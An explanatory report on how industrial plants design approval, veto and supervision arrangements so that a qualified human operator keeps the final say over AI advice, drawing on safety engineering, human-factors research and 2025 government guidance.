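# Keeping a Qualified Human Accountable When AI Advises on Industrial Control Systems

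## Control rooms, AI advice and the person who decides

An industrial control system is the equipment and software that keeps a physical process within chosen limits, such as in a power grid, pipeline, chemical plant or nuclear station. Engineers class these systems as operational technology (OT), which covers hardware and software that monitor or change physical processes. The equipment makes most adjustments automatically, while a trained operator watches from a control room and steps in when something happens that it cannot handle. AI software now forecasts, diagnoses and recommends actions for the operator, and many designs leave the final decision to that person. How much this final say matters depends a good deal on the plant.

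### From the sensor to the valve

Picture a heated vessel in which a liquid gives off hydrogen as it reacts. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built one in simulation as part of a test plant for AI agents. The reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and normally runs at 3.0 bar, roughly three times atmospheric pressure. Hydrogen leaves through a control valve on the vent line, and the pressure follows from a simple balance:

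dn/dt = r − F and P = nRT/V

Here n is the amount of hydrogen gas in the vessel, r the rate at which the reaction makes it and F the rate at which it escapes. P is the pressure, T the temperature, V the volume of the gas space and R the gas constant. If the vent valve sticks half shut, F falls, n grows and P rises.

A sensor on the vessel measures that pressure and sends the value to a local controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint, the value an operator or engineer has chosen (here 3.0 bar), and calculates how far open the valve should be. It then signals the actuator, the device that moves the valve. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this chain of sensor, controller and actuator in its 2023 guide to OT security. The chain repeats a fraction of a second later. This is closed-loop control because nobody approves the individual moves. NIST's guide explains that automatic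 controllers are used because people cannot reliably act that fast and that regularly.

The reading also travels upwards. Engineers describe its route with the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels. Theodore J. Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed the model in the early 1990s, according to PERA's *What is the Purdue Model?* Level 0 holds the sensors and valves, and Level 1 the local controllers. Level 2 is the supervisory layer, with the screens that operators work from. Level 3 covers the whole site, and Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks.

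PERA's *Why Does the Enterprise Architecture Have Levels* follows a feedwater flow measurement through the levels. The Level 1 controller uses several samples a second, and the operator's display at Level 2 shows one every five seconds. At Level 3 an optimising program uses one-minute averages, at Level 4 engineers use hourly totals to judge performance, and at Level 5 planners use monthly totals to schedule maintenance. The vessel's pressure readings would be handled in much the same way. A ten-second spike would mostly disappear in a Level 3 average, so an AI tool that reads from Level 3 and an operator who reads from Level 2 can be working from different pressure readings for the same vessel.

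If the vent valve sticks, the pressure line on the Level 2 screen bends upwards and an alarm sounds. The operator can lower the setpoint, but the stuck valve will not respond. She can also cut the feed, so that there is less liquid to react, or open the blowdown valve, a separate valve that gives the gas another way out. Her command goes back down through Level 1 to the actuator, which moves the valve.

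### Why the safety system stands apart

If the operator does nothing, or does the wrong thing, a separate safety instrumented system takes over. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their plant eleven independent safety functions and did not allow the AI agents to bypass them.

If the controller and the safety system rely on the same pressure gauge, a bad gauge defeats both, which is one reason to keep the systems separate. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* describes a tank with one level transmitter and one valve to fill it, and a separate transmitter, logic unit and valve to stop it overflowing. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry body for safety engineering, adds less obvious reasons. Engineers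 change the ordinary control system far more often than the safety system, and they want to do so without disturbing or reassessing the safety system. Separation also makes it harder for an intruder in the ordinary system to reach the safety system.

*Control systems*, from the British safety regulator HSE, explains that a control system that fails often will call on the safety system often, and each call is another chance for the safety system to fail. The same reasoning applies to AI. When an operator accepts bad advice, the safety system may prevent an accident, but each time it is needed, it could fail.

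Engineers disagree about how separate control and safety systems need to be. The international standard, IEC 61511, calls for ordinary control to be as independent as the integrity of the safety system requires. ProcessOnline's *Integrating control and safety* argues that several vendors have read this selectively, as if the standard did not require physical separation. The 61508 Association reported in 2017 that systems with separate logic units on a shared network were increasingly common, but that few systems yet ran control and safety on the same logic unit.

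A safety system guards against the hazards its designers specified, often by stopping production. When Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios with nobody intervening, 18 ended in a plant stop, at a loss of $399,000 under their assumed prices. The operator has to find a better response than a shutdown after the ordinary controller can no longer handle the fault and before the plant trips. In four of the scenarios, all involving lost cooling to a condenser, none of the single actions that the researchers evaluated could have rescued the run. An inquiry into why an operator failed to act should therefore allow for the possibility that no available action would have worked.

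### Where AI comes in

Plants have used machine learning for years, mostly for prediction. The software learns from past data how some quantity behaves, then outputs a number or a category, such as tomorrow's demand or the chance that a pump will fail. ERCOT, which manages most of the Texas grid, describes its forecasting tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). They predict how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and hourly steps for up to a week. A forecast doesn't recommend an action, but it changes what operators expect and therefore what they prepare for.

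Fault diagnosis is harder to check. A vent valve stuck half shut, a pressure sensor that reads high and a heater jammed at high output can all set off a pressure alarm. Opening the blowdown valve is right for the stuck vent, but it wastes gas if the sensor is faulty and leaves the cause running if the heater is jammed. Some research tools pair a statistical monitor, which detects when readings leave their usual pattern, with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which explains the likely cause in words. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reviews diagnostic tools for a standard simulated chemical plant and finds that all of them only advise. Even after a correct diagnosis, an agent can recommend an action that hastens the shutdown, as Vyas and Mercangöz point out.

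Alhazmi's own system shows what a recommended setpoint looks like, although in his simulation no person reviews it. The model may propose, for example, a lower reactor pressure in a plant that trips at 3,000 kilopascals. It may also start one of four procedures that engineers checked beforehand, but it may not move a valve. A second program then simulates the next six hours twice, with the change and without it. It rejects any change that

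- causes a trip which would not otherwise happen,
- brings a trip forward by more than six minutes, or
- leaves less than 25 kilopascals to spare on pressure when doing nothing would have left more.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same general pattern, in which an external check comes before any equipment moves. Alhazmi's design would become an advisory system if an operator replaced the checking program. But the operator would have less exact information, because Alhazmi gave the checker exact knowledge of the plant's state and of the disturbance under way, which no control room has.

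In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a language model helped bring a reactor test rig from idle to power. From 31 measurements, it correctly attributed the zero power output to fully inserted control rods rather than broken equipment. It then recommended going up by 5% at a time, holding for 30 seconds after each step, and pausing at 80% rod position to decide whether to continue.

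AI can also offer operators several options instead of a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a transmission grid's control room that presents evidence for and against several options, so that the operator does more than accept or reject the AI's advice.

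In some plants, the software acts instead of advising an operator. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that its AI agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on a simulator of the plant. The initial results were a 10% to 15% cut in amine and steam use and far less manual intervention by operators.

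Anyone judging the output of these systems needs to know what kind of software produced it. A forecasting model returns a number that an engineer can check against what happened. A language model writes fluent text on any subject, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and it can invent sensor readings. An agent is software that uses either kind of model to choose actions and carry them out. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US agencies and partners in six other countries, places predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models typically in the business networks above. But Alhazmi, Vyas and Mercangöz have all put language models directly above the controllers in simulation.

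### One valve, three designs

In the earlier example of the vessel with the stuck vent, the pressure has reached 3.4 bar and is rising. The AI software calculates that the blowdown valve should open by a fifth.

In a human-in-the-loop design, that recommendation appears on the operator's screen and the valve stays shut until she approves it. If she is busy with another alarm, the pressure keeps rising. An advisory system is the strictest version of this design because the software has no connection to the valve, so she has to open it herself.

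In a human-on-the-loop design, the software opens a valve. The operator sees it move and can close it again, but it stays open if she is too busy to respond.

Under full autonomy, the software opens the valve, and nobody is assigned to watch it or able to stop it in time. The operator may read about it in the log at the end of her shift.

In the two designs that include an operator, an overloaded one therefore delays good advice when the valve waits for her approval, and lets a bad action stand when it doesn't wait. Researchers have defined finer scales, known as levels of automation, but people use the terms loosely. NIST applies "human in the loop" even to a monitoring system in which sensors send readings to a person and control no equipment.

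By these definitions, the ordinary pressure controller has always been a human-on-the-loop system. Few people find that alarming, because an engineer can work out in advance how the controller will respond to any reading, which nobody can do for a language model.

### Whose decision, and whose fault

Suppose she opens the blowdown valve as the software advised, but the advice was wrong. The sensor had drifted and the pressure was normal. The escaping hydrogen catches fire.

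Responsibility is the duty to perform a task, and she had it because her job on that shift was to look after that reactor. Authority is the recognised power to decide and to have the decision carried out. She did not have it, because the rules at this imaginary site required the shift supervisor's permission to open the valve, which he gave by telephone. Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision afterwards and bear its consequences. Here it falls on the plant manager, who approved the software and must answer to the regulator for both the approval and the fire. Legal liability is narrower and concerns the penalty or compensation that the law can impose. In this case it might rest with the company that owns the plant, which could then try to recover some of the money from the software's vendor.

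Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a paper for the US Department of Energy, expect AI to create new boundaries of shared risk among utilities, vendors, regulators and developers. They also note that some companies do not last, which could leave an owner with a working system and nobody to ask about it. The worst arrangement for the operator is to take the blame for a decision she had no authority to refuse.

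### What makes an operator qualified

"Qualified" can mean several things, and a person may meet one meaning without the others. A licence is a regulator's permission for a named person to do the job. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually. A certificate shows that its holder has passed an examination, as many grid operators in North America have. Plant-specific training teaches an operator how a particular unit behaves, such as which valve tends to stick and how long the vessel takes to respond. Recent practice means that the operator has lately controlled the process manually, in the plant or on a simulator.

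Recent practice is the qualification that AI is most likely to erode. An operator with a valid licence and fifteen years' service may not have brought a unit through an upset by hand for a long time if software always does it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Yokogawa counts the drop in manual intervention at Fadhili as a benefit, but it also means that operators get less practice.

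Being qualified to run the process is little evidence that someone understands the software. ERCOT hires mainly for experience with power systems, and it says few of its staff are prepared to develop and use machine-learning tools. An operator can know well how a grid behaves in a storm but be unable to tell that the forecasting model was never trained on a similar storm.

The person with the final say needs the knowledge, time and power to use it. Suppose a licensed and experienced operator sees the rising pressure line and a recommendation on her screen to open the blowdown valve. To reject the recommendation, she has to suspect the sensor, check it before the plant trips, and work for people who will accept her refusal.

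## How approval and supervision designs work

An engineer can learn a lot about whether an operator has the final say from the drawings and software settings, before anyone uses the system. They show which signals can reach a valve, what happens when nobody responds, and how many minutes the process allows. An engineer can use them to prove that refusal is impossible, for instance because the valve opens before anyone could have checked the advice. This analysis can't prove that operators will refuse bad advice when they have the chance, since an operator with twenty minutes and a large reject button may still approve everything without checking it.

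### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers came from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed, and set out ten levels of automation. Later authors reworded the levels, and the table applies the usual modern version to the blowdown valve on the reactor with the stuck vent.

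| Level | What the computer does | The blowdown valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator reads the pressure and decides alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every valve and feed change available |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The screen shows two: cut the feed or open the valve |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends opening the valve by a fifth |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | The valve opens when she clicks |
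| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The valve opens in 60 seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The valve opens and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She finds out if she calls up the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event | A message appears if the software rates the event as important |
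| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The valve opens, with no message and no way to stop it |

An advisory system stops at level 4. Human-in-the-loop designs go up to level 5, and human-on-the-loop designs start at level 6.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, because a single number for the whole system would hide the differences between them. An alarm list that sorts and filters readings belongs to the first stage. ERCOT's forecasts and the fault-diagnosis tools belong to the second, and they can be highly automated while a person still makes every decision. GridOptions works at the third stage but at a low level, because it leaves the choice open. A start-up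 sequence that runs by itself once an operator has chosen it has little automation at the third stage and a great deal at the fourth. An ordinary pressure controller is highly automated at all four.

Parasuraman and his co-authors would choose a level of automation for each stage by first assessing how it affects people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong action.

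The safety instrumented system fits the scale badly. It shuts the plant down whatever the operator wants, which is level 10, but HSE expects a protection system to show that it has acted, which is level 7. The scale combines two separate questions, whether a person can stop an action and whether the system tells her about it. It also leaves out the length of the veto period, so ten seconds and ten minutes both count as level 6. The scale is even weaker at predicting behaviour, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels do provide reasonable terms for comparing designs, and the rest of this section uses them that way.

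### Four ways to connect advice to a valve

In the slowest design, AI advice goes through the plant's management-of-change procedure, which engineers also follow before altering an alarm limit or a length of pipe. Suppose the software has analysed a month of data and recommends running the reactor at 2.9 bar instead of 3.0. An engineer writes up the proposal, process and safety specialists look for new hazards, a manager signs, and a control engineer enters the new value. A person therefore starts the action, and if nobody responds, the reactor stays at 3.0 bar. The operator has nothing to take over because the software never had control. The file holds the proposal, the review, the signatures and both values. Reviewers have days to consult sources that the AI never used, which makes this the strongest check of the four, but it is too slow to help an operator with a stuck vent.

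One-click approval is quick because the software prepares the command and the operator only has to click to send it. If the software recommends opening a valve and she does nothing, the valve stays shut. The recommendation should expire, because a valve opening calculated at 3.4 bar may be too small at 3.8 bar. To take over, she rejects the advice and moves the valve herself. The log should record the recommendation, the readings behind it, the name of the person who clicked and the time. These records don't prove that she checked anything, but the time between display and click is a clue, since two seconds is too short to compare two pressure gauges.

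A countdown reverses the default, so the software acts unless the operator cancels. It announces that the valve will open in 60 seconds, then opens it when the time runs out. Whoever chose this design judged in advance that missing a good action is worse than taking an unwanted one. In the reactor example, that judgment is correct if the vent has stuck but not if the pressure sensor has drifted.

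A veto must also stay in force when the software recalculates. If the software starts a new countdown every minute, an operator who disagrees has to keep cancelling while she looks for the real fault. She needs a switch that disables the function and leaves her in manual control of the valve. The log will show the announcement and either a veto or an expired countdown, but an expired countdown looks the same whether she agreed, was on the phone or had left the room.

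In closed-loop control within fixed limits, the software acts without anyone approving each action. Engineers might let it move the pressure setpoint anywhere between 2.8 and 3.1 bar, by no more than 0.02 bar a minute. Once an operator switches the function on, the software starts every move and carries on even if nobody responds. The operator takes back control of the setpoint by switching the function off, while the ordinary controller keeps working the valve. The log contains too many setpoint changes to read, so the useful entries are those where the setpoint sat at a limit or somebody switched the function off. The human judgement in this design lies in the choice of limits, made by engineers who may have left the site years ago.

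Limits on the setpoint don't catch every problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the vent is slowly blocking, the controller opens the valve a little further each day and the pressure line on the screen stays flat until the valve is fully open, when the pressure rises sharply. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements, such as the valve's gradual opening, and to fail obviously.

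### Gates between the optimiser and the controller

Everything faster than the paperwork needs a connection from the AI software to the controllers, and engineers can put checks on that connection. NAMUR, a German-based association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published a scheme for this called "verification of request". Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes its purpose as getting recommendations back into the control system, with a high degree of automation, without endangering the plant's safety or availability. Outside software can read plant data but can't write to a controller. It has to send a request, which passes through five steps in order:

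1. A server checks who sent the request and whether that sender may make it.
2. The server tests the request against true-or-false rules that the plant's owner has written.
3. Software translates the request, which is in general terms, into a change to a particular valve or setpoint.
4. The system checks whether the plant is in a fit state to carry out the change.
5. A last check asks whether that specific change is necessary and possible. If a request contains several changes and one is impossible, the system rejects them all.

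Each step can send feedback to the sender without revealing the plant's inner workings. The system stores every request and reply with a timestamp.

Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a small demonstration with a water tank. The outside software could request only that the tank's inlet valve open or close. When it requested that the valve close, one server identified the valve and a second found the variable that controls it. The second server then read the water level and rejected the request if the level was already below the midpoint between the tank's upper and lower thresholds, because a tank with no supply might run low.

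A gate like this stops requests from unauthorized senders, requests for forbidden changes and requests made at the wrong time, but it lets through mistaken requests that break no rule. For example, a request to close the inlet of a tank that is three-quarters full passes every test, even if there is no good reason to close it. The gate also doesn't require a person's approval. According to Pakala and Diedrich, the NAMUR scheme calls for efforts to automate the fourth step and keep people out of it. A request may fail at that step because the staff who should monitor the change are absent, but those staff don't decide whether to approve it. A plant that wants its operator to make the final decision has to add her approval to the sequence.

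Interlocks are simpler and act closer to the equipment. An interlock blocks an action that could start a hazard, such as opening a feed valve while a drain is open, and HSE notes that it does so whether the command comes from an operator or from the control system. It would therefore also block such a command from an AI tool that acts through the control system. Bainbridge preferred checking an action's effects to checking the sequence of steps, except where the sequence matters, because checking effects requires no assumption about how someone meant to achieve them. Alhazmi's simulator checks effects in this way, rejecting any setpoint that would hasten a trip.

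When the AI software fails or somebody switches it off, the ordinary controller should keep running, and engineers have to decide in advance which setpoint it will use. Keeping the last value received makes the handover smooth, but that value may be why the operator switched the software off. A conservative value fixed beforehand is safer but makes the handover abrupt. If the ordinary controller is also malfunctioning, the operator puts it in manual and positions the valve directly. The safety instrumented system stays in service throughout.

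### Seven minutes to check, decide and act

Suppose that a vessel reaches its pressure limit 12 minutes after an upset begins. The fault shows on the operator's screen after 3 minutes, and the valve needs 2 minutes to take effect. The time left for her is

12 − 3 − 2 = 7 minutes

in which she has to check the advice, decide and act. If the check means sending a colleague out to read a gauge in the plant, and that takes 10 minutes, the answer arrives at minute 13. The vessel passed its limit a minute earlier. Her approval is nominal, because she has to give it or withhold it before she can know anything that the screen didn't already show her.

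Earlier warning from the AI wouldn't fix this design. Even if the software caught the fault the instant it began, she would have to send the last useful command at minute 10, and the field check would take all ten minutes. A second pressure gauge that she can read from her chair would help much more, and so would a way to slow the process. If cutting the feed moves the limit from minute 12 to minute 25, she has 20 minutes instead of 7, though some production is lost unnecessarily if the alarm was false. Bainbridge called this buying time, and thought it worked only if operators had practised the response until it was automatic.

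Process-safety engineers do the same calculation more strictly. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, the safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) add up the time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. The total must fit within a maximum response time, which they usually want to be no more than half the time the process allows. They also want that maximum to be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to troubleshoot in the plant. The vessel allows 9 minutes from the alarm, and half of that is 4.5 minutes, which is too short even for a response from the control room.

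The consultants allow 5 minutes for the decision alone when the signal is clear and the process simple, and 10 when the operator must work out the cause. The 10-minute figure comes from estimates for nuclear control rooms, which gave a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99% after 40. It is deliberately generous, since the consultants say a decision on a suitable alarm normally takes less than a minute. But a pressure alarm with several possible causes, like the reactor's, needs diagnosis. Under this method, the vessel's owner couldn't count on the operator at all, with or without AI, and would have to install something faster or show by other means that the operator can respond in time.

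The budget is also realistic only if she is free when the alarm sounds. An upset usually produces more than one alarm, and dealing with the others uses up part of the seven minutes. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* makes the people who design the alarms responsible for giving each one a defined response and setting it early enough for the operator to complete that response before the situation gets worse. The same could apply to AI recommendations. A recommendation that arrives too late for anyone to check should go to an automatic system or not be sent at all.

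### When an operator counts as a protection layer

Engineers who estimate the risk of an accident often give the operator a number. In layer of protection analysis they start from how often an upset happens and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = upset frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

If the vent sticks once in ten years, the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred, the vessel exceeds its limit about once in 10,000 years.

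The usual figure for an operator's probability of failure in a well-designed system is one in ten. HSE thinks one in a hundred may be achievable at best, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures cover more than the person, because HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve as a single safety function. If a site claims that the function cuts the risk by more than a factor of ten, the function becomes a safety instrumented system that includes the operator.

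A site can take credit for an alarm and the operator's response as a layer of protection only if they meet certain criteria. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* requires them to be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. In practice, the site needs a written guide for each alarm and training for everyone who might be on shift, including stand-ins. It also needs drills, because an operator often has no time to look anything up, as Bridges (2017) stresses in an earlier paper, *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*.

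Bridges and colleagues report such drills from three companies. A supervisor handed a randomly chosen operator an index card that described an alarm, then timed the response. No operator failed in 98 tests across 12 alarms, and average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. This is good evidence that trained operators can carry out a known response, if one accepts the companies' view that results from similar tasks can be pooled. It is weak evidence about any single alarm, because some alarms had only five tests, and an operator who failed three times in ten would still pass five in a row about one time in six. Operators also learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills did not test whether they would notice it. The card's description was always accurate, and no drill included a wrong recommendation.

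AI causes the most trouble for independence. The multiplication above works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons, so the consultants' rule is that no single failure may disable two of them. In the example of the drifting pressure sensor, the AI software reads 3.4 bar and recommends opening the blowdown valve. The operator checks the pressure on her screen, sees 3.4 bar and agrees, but her screen shows the same bad reading the AI used. If she asks a language model to explain its advice, the explanation will be based on that reading too.

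Some invented figures show how much the independence of a check matters. If the AI's advice is wrong in 5% of cases and an operator using an independent check misses one wrong recommendation in ten, bad advice gets through in 0.5% of cases. If four-fifths of the bad advice comes from faulty sensors and she checks it against those same sensors, she catches none of that portion. She still misses a tenth of the rest, so bad advice gets through in 4.1% of cases (4% plus 0.1%), about eight times as often. For the reactor, an independent check would be a second gauge with its own connection to the vessel, or the flow through the vent, which falls if the vent has stuck half shut but not if the sensor has drifted.

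Bridges and colleagues wrote two further rules for ordinary alarms that also bear on AI advice. The first gives an operator no credit for correcting her own mistake, because whatever caused it, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, is probably still there. An operator who has just approved bad advice is in much the same position, so engineers shouldn't count her as the safeguard against its effects. The second gives no credit for diagnosing a novel fault. The one-in-ten figure applies to a rehearsed response to a clear signal, whereas people who want a human to have the final say over AI usually have in mind an operator who realises that the software has met something new and gone wrong. An owner may have good reasons to want her there for that, but can't use the figure from alarm drills to show that she will succeed.

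### Bainbridge's ironies

All these designs assume that the operator can still run the process. Bainbridge, then at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation undermines this ability. Her five-page paper reports no experiment of her own. She drew on other people's studies of plant operators and pilots, and most of her argument concerns the effects of how designers divide the work between operators and machines.

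"Ironies of Automation" by Lisanne Bainbridge argues that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator watches the automation and takes over when it fails, but the manual skills needed to take over fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching a screen may have lost that smooth control without noticing, and has to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

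The operator's knowledge also fades, and she needs a current picture of the process. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, while the operator in the time budget has seven minutes.

Laboratory studies of attention found that even highly motivated people can't keep a useful watch on a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. And if the owner installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. An operator who reviews AI recommendations all day is in the same position. Bainbridge thought that people who follow advice also react more slowly and get no practice in working things out.

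The consultants' method for estimating operator error gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Bridges and colleagues start from a minimum error rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by a practice factor:

practice factor = (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1000)²

Here n is the number of times a year that an operator handles a given alarm, in drills or for real. At 12 times a year, the estimated failure rate is about 0.005. If AI takes over most of those events and n falls to 1, the estimate more than quadruples, to about 0.022. If the operator also has only about two-thirds of the time normally needed, the method multiplies the estimate by ten, to 0.22, and the operator no longer counts as a protection layer. The exact values deserve little weight because the formula is the consultancy's own adaptation of a method from the nuclear industry, but the trend of more failures with less practice agrees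 with Bainbridge.

The simplest answer she gave to her own argument is for operators to practise, either by running the process by hand for a short period each shift or, where that isn't feasible, by using a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for unknown faults has to teach general strategies. Operators need the most training at plants where the automation almost never fails, because they get the least experience there, but the cost of training is also hardest to justify at those plants.

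Regularly operating the real plant manually maintains operators' skills but reduces efficiency somewhat. Operators may want manual operation more than managers do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Adaptive automation gives the computer more to do when the operator is busy and less when she isn't. In a 1979 study, the computer stepped in when a person controlling by hand had one other task waiting, or three if an autopilot was doing the controlling. The operator has to know at every moment which tasks the computer has taken, so that she knows which are still hers. Operators also may not want help when the designer expects them to. Another researcher whom Bainbridge quotes saw operators leave the work to the computer when they had little to do and override it when they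 had a lot. Bainbridge doesn't raise the problem of practice. If the computer always takes over in the busiest moments, the operator gets no practice in the conditions she is there to handle.

### Designing for intervention

Recent proposals assume that nobody will watch the AI all the time, and try to make occasional intervention work. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that a stop button, which some laws require, isn't enough because it ends the process when the operator may only want to change one thing and let the automation continue. He lists milder options, such as pausing the software, taking over detailed control for a while, rejecting a single decision, or changing a threshold for the current case.

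In one of his examples, software detects pressure fluctuations in a pump and recommends replacing it, but the operator suspects a false alarm, which he says is common when such systems are new. She can reject the advice, keep a spare pump ready and see whether the old one lasts. She can also raise the threshold for what counts as a worrying fluctuation, then check whether the software would still have caught past failures. She learns about both the pump and the software this way. The approach requires a spare and time to wait, so it would not suit a reactor with seven minutes left.

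Herrmann treats every intervention as temporary. The automation resumes after a set time or event, so nobody can forget to switch it back on. Safety engineers tend to do the opposite. HSE says a trip shouldn't reset itself without adequate justification, since the cause may still be there. The safer rule for AI advice probably depends on why the operator stepped in. If she paused the software during maintenance, it can resume by itself, but if she switched it off because she distrusted a sensor, it should stay off until someone has checked that sensor.

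In power-grid research, Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for an AI agent that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence is low, so that she has time to catch up on the situation. This would give her some of the preparation that Bainbridge's manual operators had, provided that the confidence figure is reliable. In their own framework, the operator can choose how she and the AI work together, and some of the support requires her to contribute an answer rather than only receive one. That should help make up for lost practice, but it takes time, and she is most likely to choose the quick mode when she is busy.

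In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They set three increasingly difficult goals for the person overseeing the AI: taking over when it fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

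These designs also divide oversight into layers, one for real-time decisions and another for the system's behaviour over weeks or months. The second layer suits control rooms because its engineers have time to go through a month of logs and find approvals that took two seconds, countdowns that nobody answered, or vetoes that all involve the same pressure sensor. They can then replace the sensor, fit a second gauge or remove the approval button.

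## What laws, licences and official guidance require

Regulations and licences are good evidence of who is supposed to decide and whom an investigator will question afterwards. They are much weaker evidence of what happens during a shift, because a company can give an operator full authority in its manual and still discourage her from using it. These documents also differ in legal force. A US reactor operator can lose her licence for breaking the rules, but a company can ignore the main official guidance on AI in industrial plants without breaking the law.

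### The 2025 guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, with seven partner agencies, published a set of principles as guidance on using machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology (OT). Its statement on responsibility is brief: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety here means the physical safety of people and property.

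The sentence doesn't identify the humans. In the reactor example, they could be the operator who opened the blowdown valve, the engineer who set the software's limits or the manager who bought the software. The US law firm Pillsbury paraphrases the principle to mean that operators remain responsible for safety. In this kind of document, "operators" often means the companies that run plants, but someone working in a control room could easily think it means her.

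The agencies leave accountability to each company, but advise it to define the roles of data owners, model developers and the people who use the system, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the agencies don't explain how to divide that liability, and it expects disputes about cause and fault when nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached its output.

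The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because the models are unreliable and an invented reading could mislead the person deciding. They don't define a safety decision. Opening the blowdown valve as pressure rises must be one, but lowering a setpoint to save steam may or may not be, depending on how much margin it uses up. The advice also leaves it largely unclear when recommending a decision amounts to making it. If a language model recommends opening the valve and the operator approves after two seconds, the decision is formally hers, even though she had little time to check the recommendation.

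The agencies advise companies to limit how much AI controls equipment directly without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the software's response. Since the guidance doesn't ban such control, an owner could follow it and still run something like Yokogawa's agents at Fadhili. In its summary, the NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, asks for a human in the loop in critical decisions, which leaves the owner to decide which ones are critical.

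The agencies treat advice and direct control differently. They suggest sending recommendations from more passive systems through the plant's existing change-management process, the slowest of the four routes by which advice reaches the equipment. They warn that a problem with an active system can escalate before operators know about it. Where AI updates the control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human involvement.

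Some of the advice would help the operator check a recommendation. CISA and its partners want companies to train staff to validate AI output against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. The operator needed this kind of independent check in the example of the drifting pressure sensor. CISA and its partners also encourage operators to ask for explanations, but say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for OT.

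They also want owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a pump develops a fault on one day in a hundred, and the software flags 95% of the faulty days and 5% of the healthy ones. In 1,000 days it flags 9.5 of the 10 faulty days and 49.5 of the 990 healthy ones, so only about one warning in six is right. An operator who rejects most of these warnings may be doing her job well, but a manager who counts only her rejections would think she was doing it badly.

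The guidance recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. The separate identity lets an investigator tell the software's recommendations from the operator's commands. The guidance also recommends being able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds for doing so set in advance. Contracts should let the company disable AI features. They should also require the vendor to disclose any signs it has found that its AI can give improper advice, since a vendor with many customers may discover a fault that no single plant would notice.

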